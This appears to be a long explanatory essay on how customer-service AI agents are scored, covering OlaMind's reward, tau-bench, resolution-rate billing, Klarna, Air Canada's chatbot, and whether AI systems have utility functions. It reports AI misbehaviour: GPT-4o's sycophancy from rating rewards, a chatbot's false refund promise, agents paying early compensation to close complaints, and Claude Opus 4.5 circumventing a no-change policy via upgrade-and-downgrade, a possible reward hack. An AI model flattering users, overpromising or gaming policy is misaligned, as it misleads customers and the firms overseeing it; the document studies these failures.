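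All these ratings come from language models playing customers, 80 in each test. This matters because such raters can miss a promise the agent can't keep. In one published conversation, a customer refuses to send a photo and demands a refund, and the agent promises to start the refund process immediately. The conversation got full marks for logic, even though the agent could only chat or issue a voucher.

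### OlaMind's nine components

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested its customer-service model OlaMind on real users. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights of OlaMind's final reward, which is unusual for a system in commercial use.

| Component | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality, such as understanding and empathy | 0 to 1 | 1 |
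| Policy compliance | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Tool calling: using the right software tool correctly | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Rubric written for the particular request | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Rule match: avoiding prohibited terms | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Business risk: avoiding overpromising, insults and the like | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Correct format | 0 or 1 | 0.2 |
| Length | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Hallucination: a false or unsupported claim | −1 or 0 | 3 |

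A perfect reply scores 6.2, and a reply that is perfect except for one made-up fact scores 3.2. An accurate but mediocre reply, with half marks on the first four components and no other faults, scores 4.2, so it ranks above the reply with the made-up fact. But because the score is a weighted sum, an accurate reply ranks below the one with the made-up fact if its marks on those four components average less than 0.25.

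The length penalty is milder than deducting points for every turn. A reply loses no points up to a reference length, then loses them steadily until the penalty reaches −1. If the reference is 160 tokens (words or parts of words) and the margin is another 80, a 200-token reply loses 0.5 and anything over 240 loses 1. This discourages padding without rewarding the agent for saying as little as possible.

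A language model sets the weights within the rubric for each request, based on company policy and several sample replies. For a question about how many accounts one ID card can verify, the rubric gives accuracy a weight of 5, conciseness 4 and a friendly tone 3, and subtracts 2 for misusing the ID codes that label retrieved information. The model therefore sets how much friendliness counts relative to accuracy, although a person gave the rubric as a whole the same weight as policy compliance.

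OlaMind's first round of reinforcement learning rewarded only the first four of these components. On the strongest of the three underlying models, dialogue quality reached 4.25 out of 5, up from 3.28 before any training, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 23.7% to 38.1%. Most of that increase had already appeared when the model learned to imitate good examples, and rewarding quality did little to undo it. After a second round with all nine components, the hallucination rate fell to 19.7% and dialogue quality slipped to 4.03. Without the hallucination component, the rate was higher, at 27.7% according to the paper's text and 32.7% according to its table.

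ByteDance then split users at random between OlaMind and the language model it was already using.

| Service | Sessions | Change in sessions that users marked as resolved | Change in sessions passed to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | 14,100 | +28.92% | −6.08% |
| Livestream support | 8,800 | +18.42% | −7.12% |

The results table gives changes but not the underlying rates, so it doesn't show how many more customers got help. The results are still stronger evidence than a simulated rating, because neither measure was part of the reward. OlaMind was not trained to make users press a "resolved" button, but they pressed it more often. Conversations also became more than 20% shorter. The number of conversations passed to a human is harder to interpret, because it falls both when an agent solves the problem and when it makes a human harder to reach.

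### Checking the database instead of the conversation

Benchmarks, which compare agents on the same tasks, can avoid asking anyone's opinion. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated shops and airlines with databases of customers, orders and flights. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing the database. The reward is

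r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything necessary. A factor is 0 if its condition isn't met.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent must process the return and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages. An agent that processes the return correctly but mentions only the first figure scores 0. Sometimes the agent has to refuse the customer's first request, such as when an airline's policy forbids changes to a basic economy ticket.

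This works because Yao and colleagues wrote each task to have only one correct outcome, and ran trial conversations to find and remove ambiguities. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises the method for removing subjectivity from the assessment, though the people who write the task and the policy still make subjective judgments, which are easier to inspect. The check can miss mistakes made on the way to the right result, such as processing the return before the customer has agreed to it.

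A firm with thousands of customers also needs an agent that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With 6 successes in 8 trials, pass^1 is 75%, but pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. The older measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 100%, because it failed only twice. A programmer can try four solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one conversation.

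When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks. Its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So the model could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telephone support in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a fix. Agents did much worse at this than when they could do everything themselves. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports both pass@k and pass^k on this benchmark. However, scores from different papers may not be comparable. *MAD-OPD* (2026) follows a default that excludes crashed conversations, even when the agent's own malformed request caused the crash. If an agent succeeds in 60 conversations out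 of 100 and 10 others crash, it scores 67% under this rule, but would score 60% if crashes counted as failures. Papers also use different language models to play the customer.

Recent tests on simulated phone calls suggest that customer service is still difficult for AI agents. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can freeze, cancel, replace or activate credit cards at an imaginary bank. It is meant to improve on "containment", a common industry measure of the share of calls that the automated system resolves without a human. On some calls, the right result is to refuse the request or redirect the caller. A harder follow-up, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), has callers make several requests against background noise. The 14 voice-agent set-ups it tested completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of calls. Callers often accepted an incorrect outcome, so a satisfaction rating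 would have missed many of the failures.

### Goals without numbers

Many agents have no numeric score once they are in use. Instead, the firm describes the job to a general-purpose language model in a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. Zhang (2025) wrote sample system prompts for ten services in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. The car dealer's agent should make the buyer happy, "ensure the company does not lose profit" and uphold company policy. The airline's agent should reduce travellers' stress and "protect revenue while retaining loyalty". Neither prompt specifies how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

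Suppose a traveller asks the airline to waive a 100-dollar change fee, and policy lets the agent grant or refuse goodwill payments of up to 150 dollars. Suppose also that waiving the fee would raise the chance that the traveller flies with the airline again from 60% to 80%. If a returning customer is worth 400 dollars in future profit, the waiver brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 400 = 80 dollars, which is less than the 100 dollars it costs. If a returning customer is worth 600 dollars, the expected gain is 120 dollars, which is more than the cost. The agent has to decide without these figures, because the prompt gives neither the probabilities nor the value of a returning customer.

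In practice, then, the model makes the trade-off in each reply. The result depends on its training, which wasn't designed for this airline, and on how the customer words the request. It can also vary widely between models. The Meituan tests gave written business prompts to two models from the same Qwen family, neither of them trained further for the task. On the harder set of customers, the smaller model gave vouchers in 77.5% of conversations and the larger one in 37.9%. A firm that switched from the smaller model to the larger would have cut its vouchers by about half, even if nobody there had decided to give fewer.

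The firm can take some of these decisions back by building limits into the agent's tools. In τ-bench, the software rejects any payment method that is not in the customer's profile, however persuasive the customer is. But the airline's baggage allowances appear only in the policy document, so the agent itself has to enter the number of bags the customer must pay for. Similarly, the software can enforce a spending cap, but if the cap appears only in the prompt, the agent has to apply it. Even when the software enforces the cap, the agent still decides who gets money below it.

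## What do customer-service scores leave out?

Many firms buy a customer-service agent without ever writing a reward function for it. They judge the agent by a few figures, such as the share of conversations it resolves, the cost per contact and the ratings customers leave. Firms use these figures to decide which agent to keep and which settings to change, so the figures serve the same purpose as a written reward function. On each measure, some bad results score as good ones.

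### What counts as a resolution?

The software firm Intercom sells an agent called Fin and charges by result, usually $0.99 for a chat or email conversation. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second kind an "assumed resolution". Intercom says it charges even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human.

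Customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up can both end a chat in silence, so a bot can raise its resolution rate by making people give up. Suppose two bots each handle 1,000 conversations. The first tells customers how to reach a human when it can't help, while the second gives long, confident answers and never mentions that option.

| | Bot that offers a human | Bot that doesn't |
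|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 600 | 450 |
| Not solved, customer asks for a human | 350 | 250 |
| Not solved, customer gives up | 50 | 300 |
| Resolutions counted | 650 | 750 |
| Charge at $0.99 each | $643.50 | $742.50 |

The second bot has a resolution rate of 75%, against 65% for the first, although it solves a quarter fewer problems. The firm also pays more for each problem solved, $1.65 instead of $1.07. Intercom cancels the charge if a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. That would cancel the charge for some of the 300 who gave up, but not for those who phone instead or move to a competitor.

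The definition also favours answering over asking. When a customer sends a vague message and goes quiet after Fin's reply, Intercom counts a resolution if Fin guessed at an answer but not if it asked a clarifying question. A phone call counts as resolved once the caller has had an answer and the line disconnects "for any reason". Even a request for a person counts as resolved if the firm has set Fin to collect details before a handover and the customer then stops replying.

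These billing rules also determine the resolution rate that firms look at when they compare Fin with other agents, though the rules aren't evidence that Fin has learned to exploit them. Intercom reports an average resolution rate of 67% across more than 7,000 teams, which can include both confirmed and assumed resolutions. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* describes a standard report that charts the two separately, so a client can check its own split. The report also includes a customer-experience rating from 1 to 5.

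One client checked Fin's resolutions by hand. According to *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, Fin had been involved in 40 tickets over four weeks and the system marked 16 as resolved, but 9 of those were "not solved by Fin at all". On those counts, the true resolution rate was 7 in 40, or 17.5%, instead of 40%. This is a tiny sample from an unhappy customer, so it is weak evidence of Fin's average rate, but it shows how much the recorded and true rates can differ.

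Zendesk separates "contained" resolutions, which the AI agent handles without human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the headline resolution rate used to include only verified resolutions but includes both kinds from 18 May 2026. If 400 conversations out of 1,000 are verified and 200 are contained, the rate rises from 40% to 60% without any customer getting better service. Zendesk warned its clients to expect an increase, and it still bills only for verified resolutions.

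Verification can also go wrong. Zendesk's earlier rule required 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the bot's response was relevant, but a relevant response can still be wrong.

### Cheaper service at Klarna

Cost is much easier to measure than whether the customer's problem was solved. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its service, and that the result was lower quality (reprinted in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025).

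Klarna kept its AI when it began hiring people again, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first". The hiring began as a pilot with two remote workers, meant to be the first of a new group that would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced human agents. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers always to be able to reach a human.

Later that month, Klarna reported that its customer-service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years, while customer satisfaction had held steady (CX Dive, 2025). By the third quarter, Siemiatkowski said the AI agent was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive (2025) reported these figures alongside the view of Forrester analyst Kate Leggett that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. Siemiatkowski has since said that Klarna is hiring more people in "everything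 customer facing" (PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*).

Quality can fall while average satisfaction stays the same, because higher ratings on some questions can offset lower ratings on others. Suppose that 90% of questions are simple, and that faster answers raise their average rating from 4.0 to 4.1. The other 10% are hard, and their average rating drops from 4.0 to 3.1. The overall average is 0.9 × 4.1 + 0.1 × 3.1 = 4.0, as before. Klarna may not fit this pattern, since Siemiatkowski may have been referring to the outsourced human agents, or to a kind of quality that customers don't rate.

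Cost per transaction also omits the future profit a firm loses when a customer leaves. Klarna saves 13 cents a transaction, or $130 per 1,000. If a lost customer would have brought in $130 of future profit (an invented figure), losing one extra customer per 1,000 transactions would cancel the saving. The loss would appear in next year's revenue, not in the service budget.

### Ratings that reward flattery

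Even when customers are asked directly, their ratings can favour answers that please them over answers that help. OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, a general assistant whose users give the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that many support chats ask for.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

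Adding users' ratings to a reward can outweigh the existing reward even if nobody lowers its weight. Say the existing reward gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If designers add the ratings with a weight of 0.25, the candid reply still scores higher, 0.925 to 0.825. With a weight of 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.5 to 1.3.

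OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. The automated tests it used to approve releases looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect of people being flattered. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days later and has called the release "the wrong call".

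In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings of support chats are also short-term feedback, because customers usually give them when the chat ends.

### A false promise at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

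Moffatt bought the tickets at full price, flew, and applied within days. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is accurate and another isn't.

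Rivers found Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, based on the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and fees, the total was 812.02 dollars.

This conversation would probably have counted as a success on all the measures so far. Moffatt got a clear answer and left without asking for a human. The chat cost almost nothing, and a rating taken that day might well have been good. Moffatt complained later through a refund form and by email, so a rule that cancels a resolution only when the customer returns to the same chat would still have counted this one as resolved. The airline was not ordered to pay until 15 months after the conversation.

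If a bot makes one such promise in every 500 conversations and each customer claims compensation, the damages alone average about 1.30 dollars a conversation. A score can include this cost if its designer thinks of it. ByteDance's OlaMind, for example, loses three points for a false claim. But a judge that saw the conversation without the policy would have found nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer.

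### Good service or an exploited loophole?

A firm worried about false promises might score its agent on how closely it follows the written policy. The benchmark τ²-bench does roughly this by checking each result against a fixed correct answer. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported an unexpected result from the benchmark's airline tasks, in which another of its models played the customers.

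The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the agent is supposed to refuse them in the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 instead tried other ways to help, according to its system card, a report on the model's testing. It sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted. In other cases, it used the rules that let basic economy passengers change cabin and passengers in higher cabins change flights. It upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight, sometimes with the option of downgrading again afterwards. These solutions were graded as failures.

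There is a good case that this was excellent service. The policy allows all reservations, including basic economy, to change cabin, so the airline had approved every step in writing. The customer paid for the upgrade. Some of these customers were in difficulty, such as one whose relative had died, and a human agent who knew the rules well enough to help them might be praised for it. An agent that refuses permitted requests because it suspects the airline would dislike them is also making up policy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* agrees, calling the solution "insightful (and legitimate)".

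The opposing case starts from why airlines sell tickets that passengers can't change. Suppose basic economy costs $200 and ordinary economy $260. The extra $60 buys flexibility that most passengers never use. If basic economy passengers can wait until their plans change to pay the $60, they have little reason to pay it in advance. If they can then downgrade and get the $60 back, the ban on changes has no effect. The system card takes this view, describing the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent" and the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. Anthropic also concedes in the announcement that such cleverness could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

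The two versions should be judged differently. A customer who upgrades and stays upgraded has at least paid for a flexible ticket, and many airlines would accept that. A customer who upgrades, changes the flight and downgrades again ends up with a changed basic economy ticket, which the policy was clearly meant to prevent. It is also unusual for a loophole to lower a system's score, as Claude's did because it read the policy more literally than the benchmark's designers had. The boat in the lagoon raised its score by ignoring the purpose of the race.

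Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy's stated aim was to prevent changes by any route, not just direct changes. This suggests the problem was largely the wording, which banned a method when the airline cared about the result.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 70% on the original airline tasks, level with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a version that Anthropic had corrected, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%. The corrections also covered other faults, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase. For the earlier τ-bench, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with faults such as ambiguous instructions or answer keys that contradict the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since revised its airline, retail and telecom tasks.

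### Customers who push their luck

Claude's customers were honest, but other customers try to talk an agent into refunds or credits they aren't owed. A satisfaction score would count each one who succeeds as a happy customer. Zhang tested for this in December 2025, using the ten service prompts from the previous section and 100 scripted messages, each designed to win an undue benefit. Five models each answered all 100, producing 500 replies. Two language models then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success for the customer.

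The airline agent was the easiest to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 was exploited more often overall than the other four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. There were no real customers, and the agents had no tools and sent only one reply, so a successful script produced only a promise, not a payment. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's promise because Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A customer who had tricked the agent would probably find it harder to argue reasonable reliance.

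### Paying to end a complaint

Even honest customers can get compensation for the wrong reason. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,500 complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery services. The complaints are based on real ones from the social network X, but a language model plays the customer. The simulated customer tells part of the story at first and reveals more depending on how the agent responds.

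Another model, GPT-5, then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on how well the agent treated the customer, handled the process and matched the remedy to the failure. The quality score is the average of the three. Ng and colleagues also recorded how many customers accepted the outcome and how much goodwill, or discretionary compensation, the agent offered. These are the results for five of the seven models on complaints about shops.

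| Model | Quality (1 to 5) | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.73 | 97.3% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.68 | 86.1% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.30 | 94.3% | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.02 | 78.3% | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.67 | 82.0% | 11.0 |

A firm that looked only at acceptance, the closest measure here to a resolution rate, would prefer Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though Qwen3-32B's handling was worse and it offered 63% more goodwill. If the firm looked only at spending, it would choose Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest quality of the five models.

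Qwen3-32B's high acceptance rate may be partly due to how quickly it offered money. In a separate analysis, it made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the relevant details. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31%. Ng and colleagues describe early compensation as a shortcut that agents use to close a complaint without dealing with it.

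Agents often made an offer before finding out what the complaint was. This shortcut is not simply overspending, because when Ng and colleagues gave agents the full story from the start, quality improved and the agents offered somewhat more goodwill. Most models also offered more for serious failures than for minor ones, so they could judge what a complaint deserved.

Better handling doesn't have to cost more, though. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, first on good conversations and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its quality score rose from 2.95 to 3.58 and acceptance from 79% to 96%, while its average goodwill fell from 86 to 45. Written procedures also raised GPT-5's quality score, from 3.45 to 3.92, with slightly less goodwill.

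GPT-5 was both a competitor and the main judge, which could have favoured it. Ng and colleagues therefore compared its rankings with those of three other models and checked the automatic scoring against human ratings. They did not test human service agents on the same complaints, and people under pressure to close tickets might also offer a voucher in their first reply.

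## Does every AI system have a utility function?

People who say that every AI system has a utility function may mean one of three things. They may mean that someone wrote a score and used it to build or train the system (a written score). They may mean that the system's behaviour maximises some score, whether or not anyone wrote it down (a fitting score). Or they may mean that the system contains a score and chooses actions because they lead to outcomes that rate highly on it (a pursued score).

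We can check whether a system has a written score, and many systems have none, such as a support bot that matches keywords to stock replies. Every system has a fitting score, but this is almost trivially true. Of the three kinds of score, a pursued score would best help us predict what a system will do in a new situation, but it is also the hardest to establish.

### A score that fits anything

Any system perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else. This is true even of a phone bot that answers everything a caller says with "please hold", or of the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues described.

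Writing this score requires already knowing everything the bot does, and the score adds nothing to that knowledge. We can't use it to learn whether the bot ranks solving a problem slowly above losing the caller quickly. By contrast, the claim that a chess program is trying to win takes one line to state and helps predict moves in positions nobody has seen. A score that fits a system's behavior is informative only if it is much shorter than a list of the system's actions and also predicts new ones.

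Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour run into this problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good and therefore optimal. They had to add conditions, such as preferring rewards that make the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

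Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour need not be the right one. They started from two unknowns that determine behaviour, the system's goals and how well it pursues them. Suppose a self-driving car drives past a stopped school bus. The car may be competent but give no weight to school buses, or it may give them great weight but have failed to recognise this one. It could even have the opposite goals to those its behaviour suggests, and always choose the worst action for achieving them.

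That last explanation is absurd but simple. We can add "and it wants exactly this" or "and it wants the reverse" to a short description of what the car does in only a line or two. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such degenerate explanations are always about as simple as the simplest one, so a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. An observer needs other evidence about the system's competence. In the Austin incident of January 2026, that evidence was the remote agent's wrong answer about the bus's signals, which nobody could have worked out from the car's path.

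### Paying to go round in a circle

Some argue, more ambitiously, that capable systems will come to have utility functions because inconsistent preferences lead to losses. For example, an imaginary flight-booking agent compares two flights on price, comfort and speed, and prefers whichever is better on at least two.

| Flight | Price | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | best | middle | worst |
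| Afternoon | middle | worst | best |
| Evening | worst | best | middle |

The rule produces circular preferences, though it sounds sensible. Morning beats afternoon on price and comfort, afternoon beats evening on price and speed, and evening beats morning on comfort and speed. No utility function over the three flights fits these preferences, because the morning flight's utility would have to be higher than itself.

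Suppose the agent holds a morning ticket and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A dealer offers it the evening flight, then the afternoon flight, then the morning flight, and it accepts each time. It now has its original ticket and $3 less, and after 100 rounds it has lost $300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lose things it values for nothing in return. A highly capable agent would avoid such losses, so it would obey the axioms and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Some writers on AI risk also infer that it would pursue goals in the world, gathering resources and resisting shutdown along the way.

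Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejects the final step. The "please hold" bot can't be money-pumped, because no dealer can get it to trade, yet it pursues no goal. Even the booking agent is consistent if an outcome includes the whole history and not just the final ticket. Its utility function might assign value to the swaps themselves, just as people pay to ride a carousel that brings them back to where they started. The axioms rule out circular swapping only after someone has decided what counts as an outcome, which the theorem doesn't specify.

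Shah's critics mostly accept the logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument "technically sound" but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still pressure toward such behavior. For example, a developer who noticed the booking agent's losses would give it a consistent ranking of flights, not a preference for going in circles. Training can have the same effect, because a reward based on the final bank balance weakens any habit of doing so.

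This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to pursue outcomes, and Shah himself thinks people are likely to build such systems. But the reason depends on what developers want and how they train their systems, not on the axioms, so it has to be checked for each kind of system.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step, the claim that theorems show inconsistent agents will lose out. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences obeying its axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that agents who violate the axioms lose anything. Money-pump arguments do describe such losses, but they rest on assumptions about how an agent trades, and Thornley thinks the assumptions behind the argument for completeness are doubtful.

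Suppose an agent negotiating for a traveller holds an offer of a $100 refund. It prefers that to a $95 refund, but has no preference between a seat upgrade and either refund. It isn't indifferent between them, because an agent that was indifferent between $95 and the upgrade would prefer $100 to the upgrade. A dealer could offer to swap the $100 for the upgrade, and then the upgrade for $95. The agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up $100, it refuses the $95 and keeps the upgrade. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference.

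One reply is that such an agent comes to look as if its preferences were complete. After the first swap, it acts as though it ranks the upgrade above $95, and someone who watched it long enough could write down a utility function that fits its behavior. That seems right, but the agent could equally well have kept the $100, and the observer could not have used any utility function to predict which it would do. Other critics object that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, which is mostly a dispute about words. The wider debate matters more in practice, because Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to design agents that don't resist being switched off.

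### Goals that no single number captures

An AI system can rank every possible outcome consistently and still have no utility function. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, discusses the strict priority orders that some self-driving cars use. If two or more of the ranked quantities vary continuously, no function that gives each outcome a single real number can reproduce the order.

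To see why, suppose a car ranks injury risk above delay. At each level of risk, it prefers no delay to a minute's delay, so there must be a gap between the utilities of those two plans. Gaps for different levels of risk can't overlap, because the car always prefers the lower risk. Each gap therefore contains a fraction, such as 3/8, that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so there isn't room on the number line for all the gaps.

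A weighted sum can get any one comparison right, but however large the weight, it will rank some pair of plans wrongly, as with the school bus. Penlington and colleagues therefore shrink the weights on the lower-ranked rules step by step while the planner searches, so that in the limit it follows the strict order. In a driving test, this method found better plans than the usual method of optimising one rule at a time.

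The impossibility is less absolute on a real computer because it rounds every quantity to a limited number of digits. With finitely many possible plans, some score will fit. However, that score would generally jump from one value to another, and common optimisation methods need a smooth score.

Rewards for single steps are even more limited. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They proved this for tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies and as a ranking of trajectories.

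For example, a hospital robot might meet two people in a corridor, one after the other, and return to the middle after passing each. It may pass on the left or the right, as long as it picks the same side both times. The designer wants left-left and right-right to score higher than left-right and right-left. But each step's reward depends only on that step, so the two consistent trips together earn the same four rewards as the two inconsistent ones. The two pairs have equal totals, so the consistent trips can't both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

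The designer can solve this by letting the robot remember which side it chose and penalising a switch. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom sets out when a step-by-step reward is enough. It forbids what happens here, where the robot's first choice reverses its preference about the second. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward for a small, fully specified environment or establishes that none exists. The limit is therefore a reason to check what information the reward can use, but designers seldom need to give up on rewards because of it.

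### Does training on a reward make a system want it?

Even a well-written reward may not become the system's aim. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is better understood as the thing that changes a system during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is:

change in the network = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

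During training, the reward is a multiplier. A large reward strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action, and a negative one weakens it. Once training stops, the program usually doesn't calculate the reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen whatever produced that behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes the rewards, but it has never pressed the button, so training has never strengthened a tendency to press it. Nothing guarantees that the robot will care about the button more than about rubbish.

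Turner argues that training a system on a reward doesn't automatically make it pursue that reward, but some systems might still do so. A system that can model its own training might learn to do whatever earns a high mark. The marks alone would not distinguish this from doing the job for its own sake, just as they could not distinguish doors from red things in the maze. The argument also applies less to programs that use a score when they act. A chess program that searches ahead compares estimated scores before every move and uses them to choose what to play.

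### Measuring the utilities of language models

Language models seem unlikely to have a utility function, since their developers first train them to predict text and then adjust them with many different rewards. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether one fits them anyway. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. They were generally asked each question ten times, and the order of the options was also swapped.

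They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these to the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This worked better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the booking agent's, compared with 25% for random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to fit them. For larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility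 option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. This is some evidence that the models pursue a score, but it shows only that they contain this information, which may have little effect on what they do.

The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in a given country. If two countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b are worth one life in the other, because ln(10) ≈ 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

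That result depends heavily on the form of the question. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025), it valued lives equally across countries. A forced choice can't separate a real preference from a habitual way of breaking ties. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, finding that models without a clear preference often pick "A" every time or "B" every time. Swapping the order of the options turns that habit into an even split, but it can't remove a habit tied to the country's name instead of the letter.

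The two teams also disagree about how stable the answers are. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, typing errors and different phrasings. Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions about values and changed only the order or format of the possible answers. This often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. Small shifts that would distort a comparison between similar outcomes may have little effect on a ranking of 500 very different ones.

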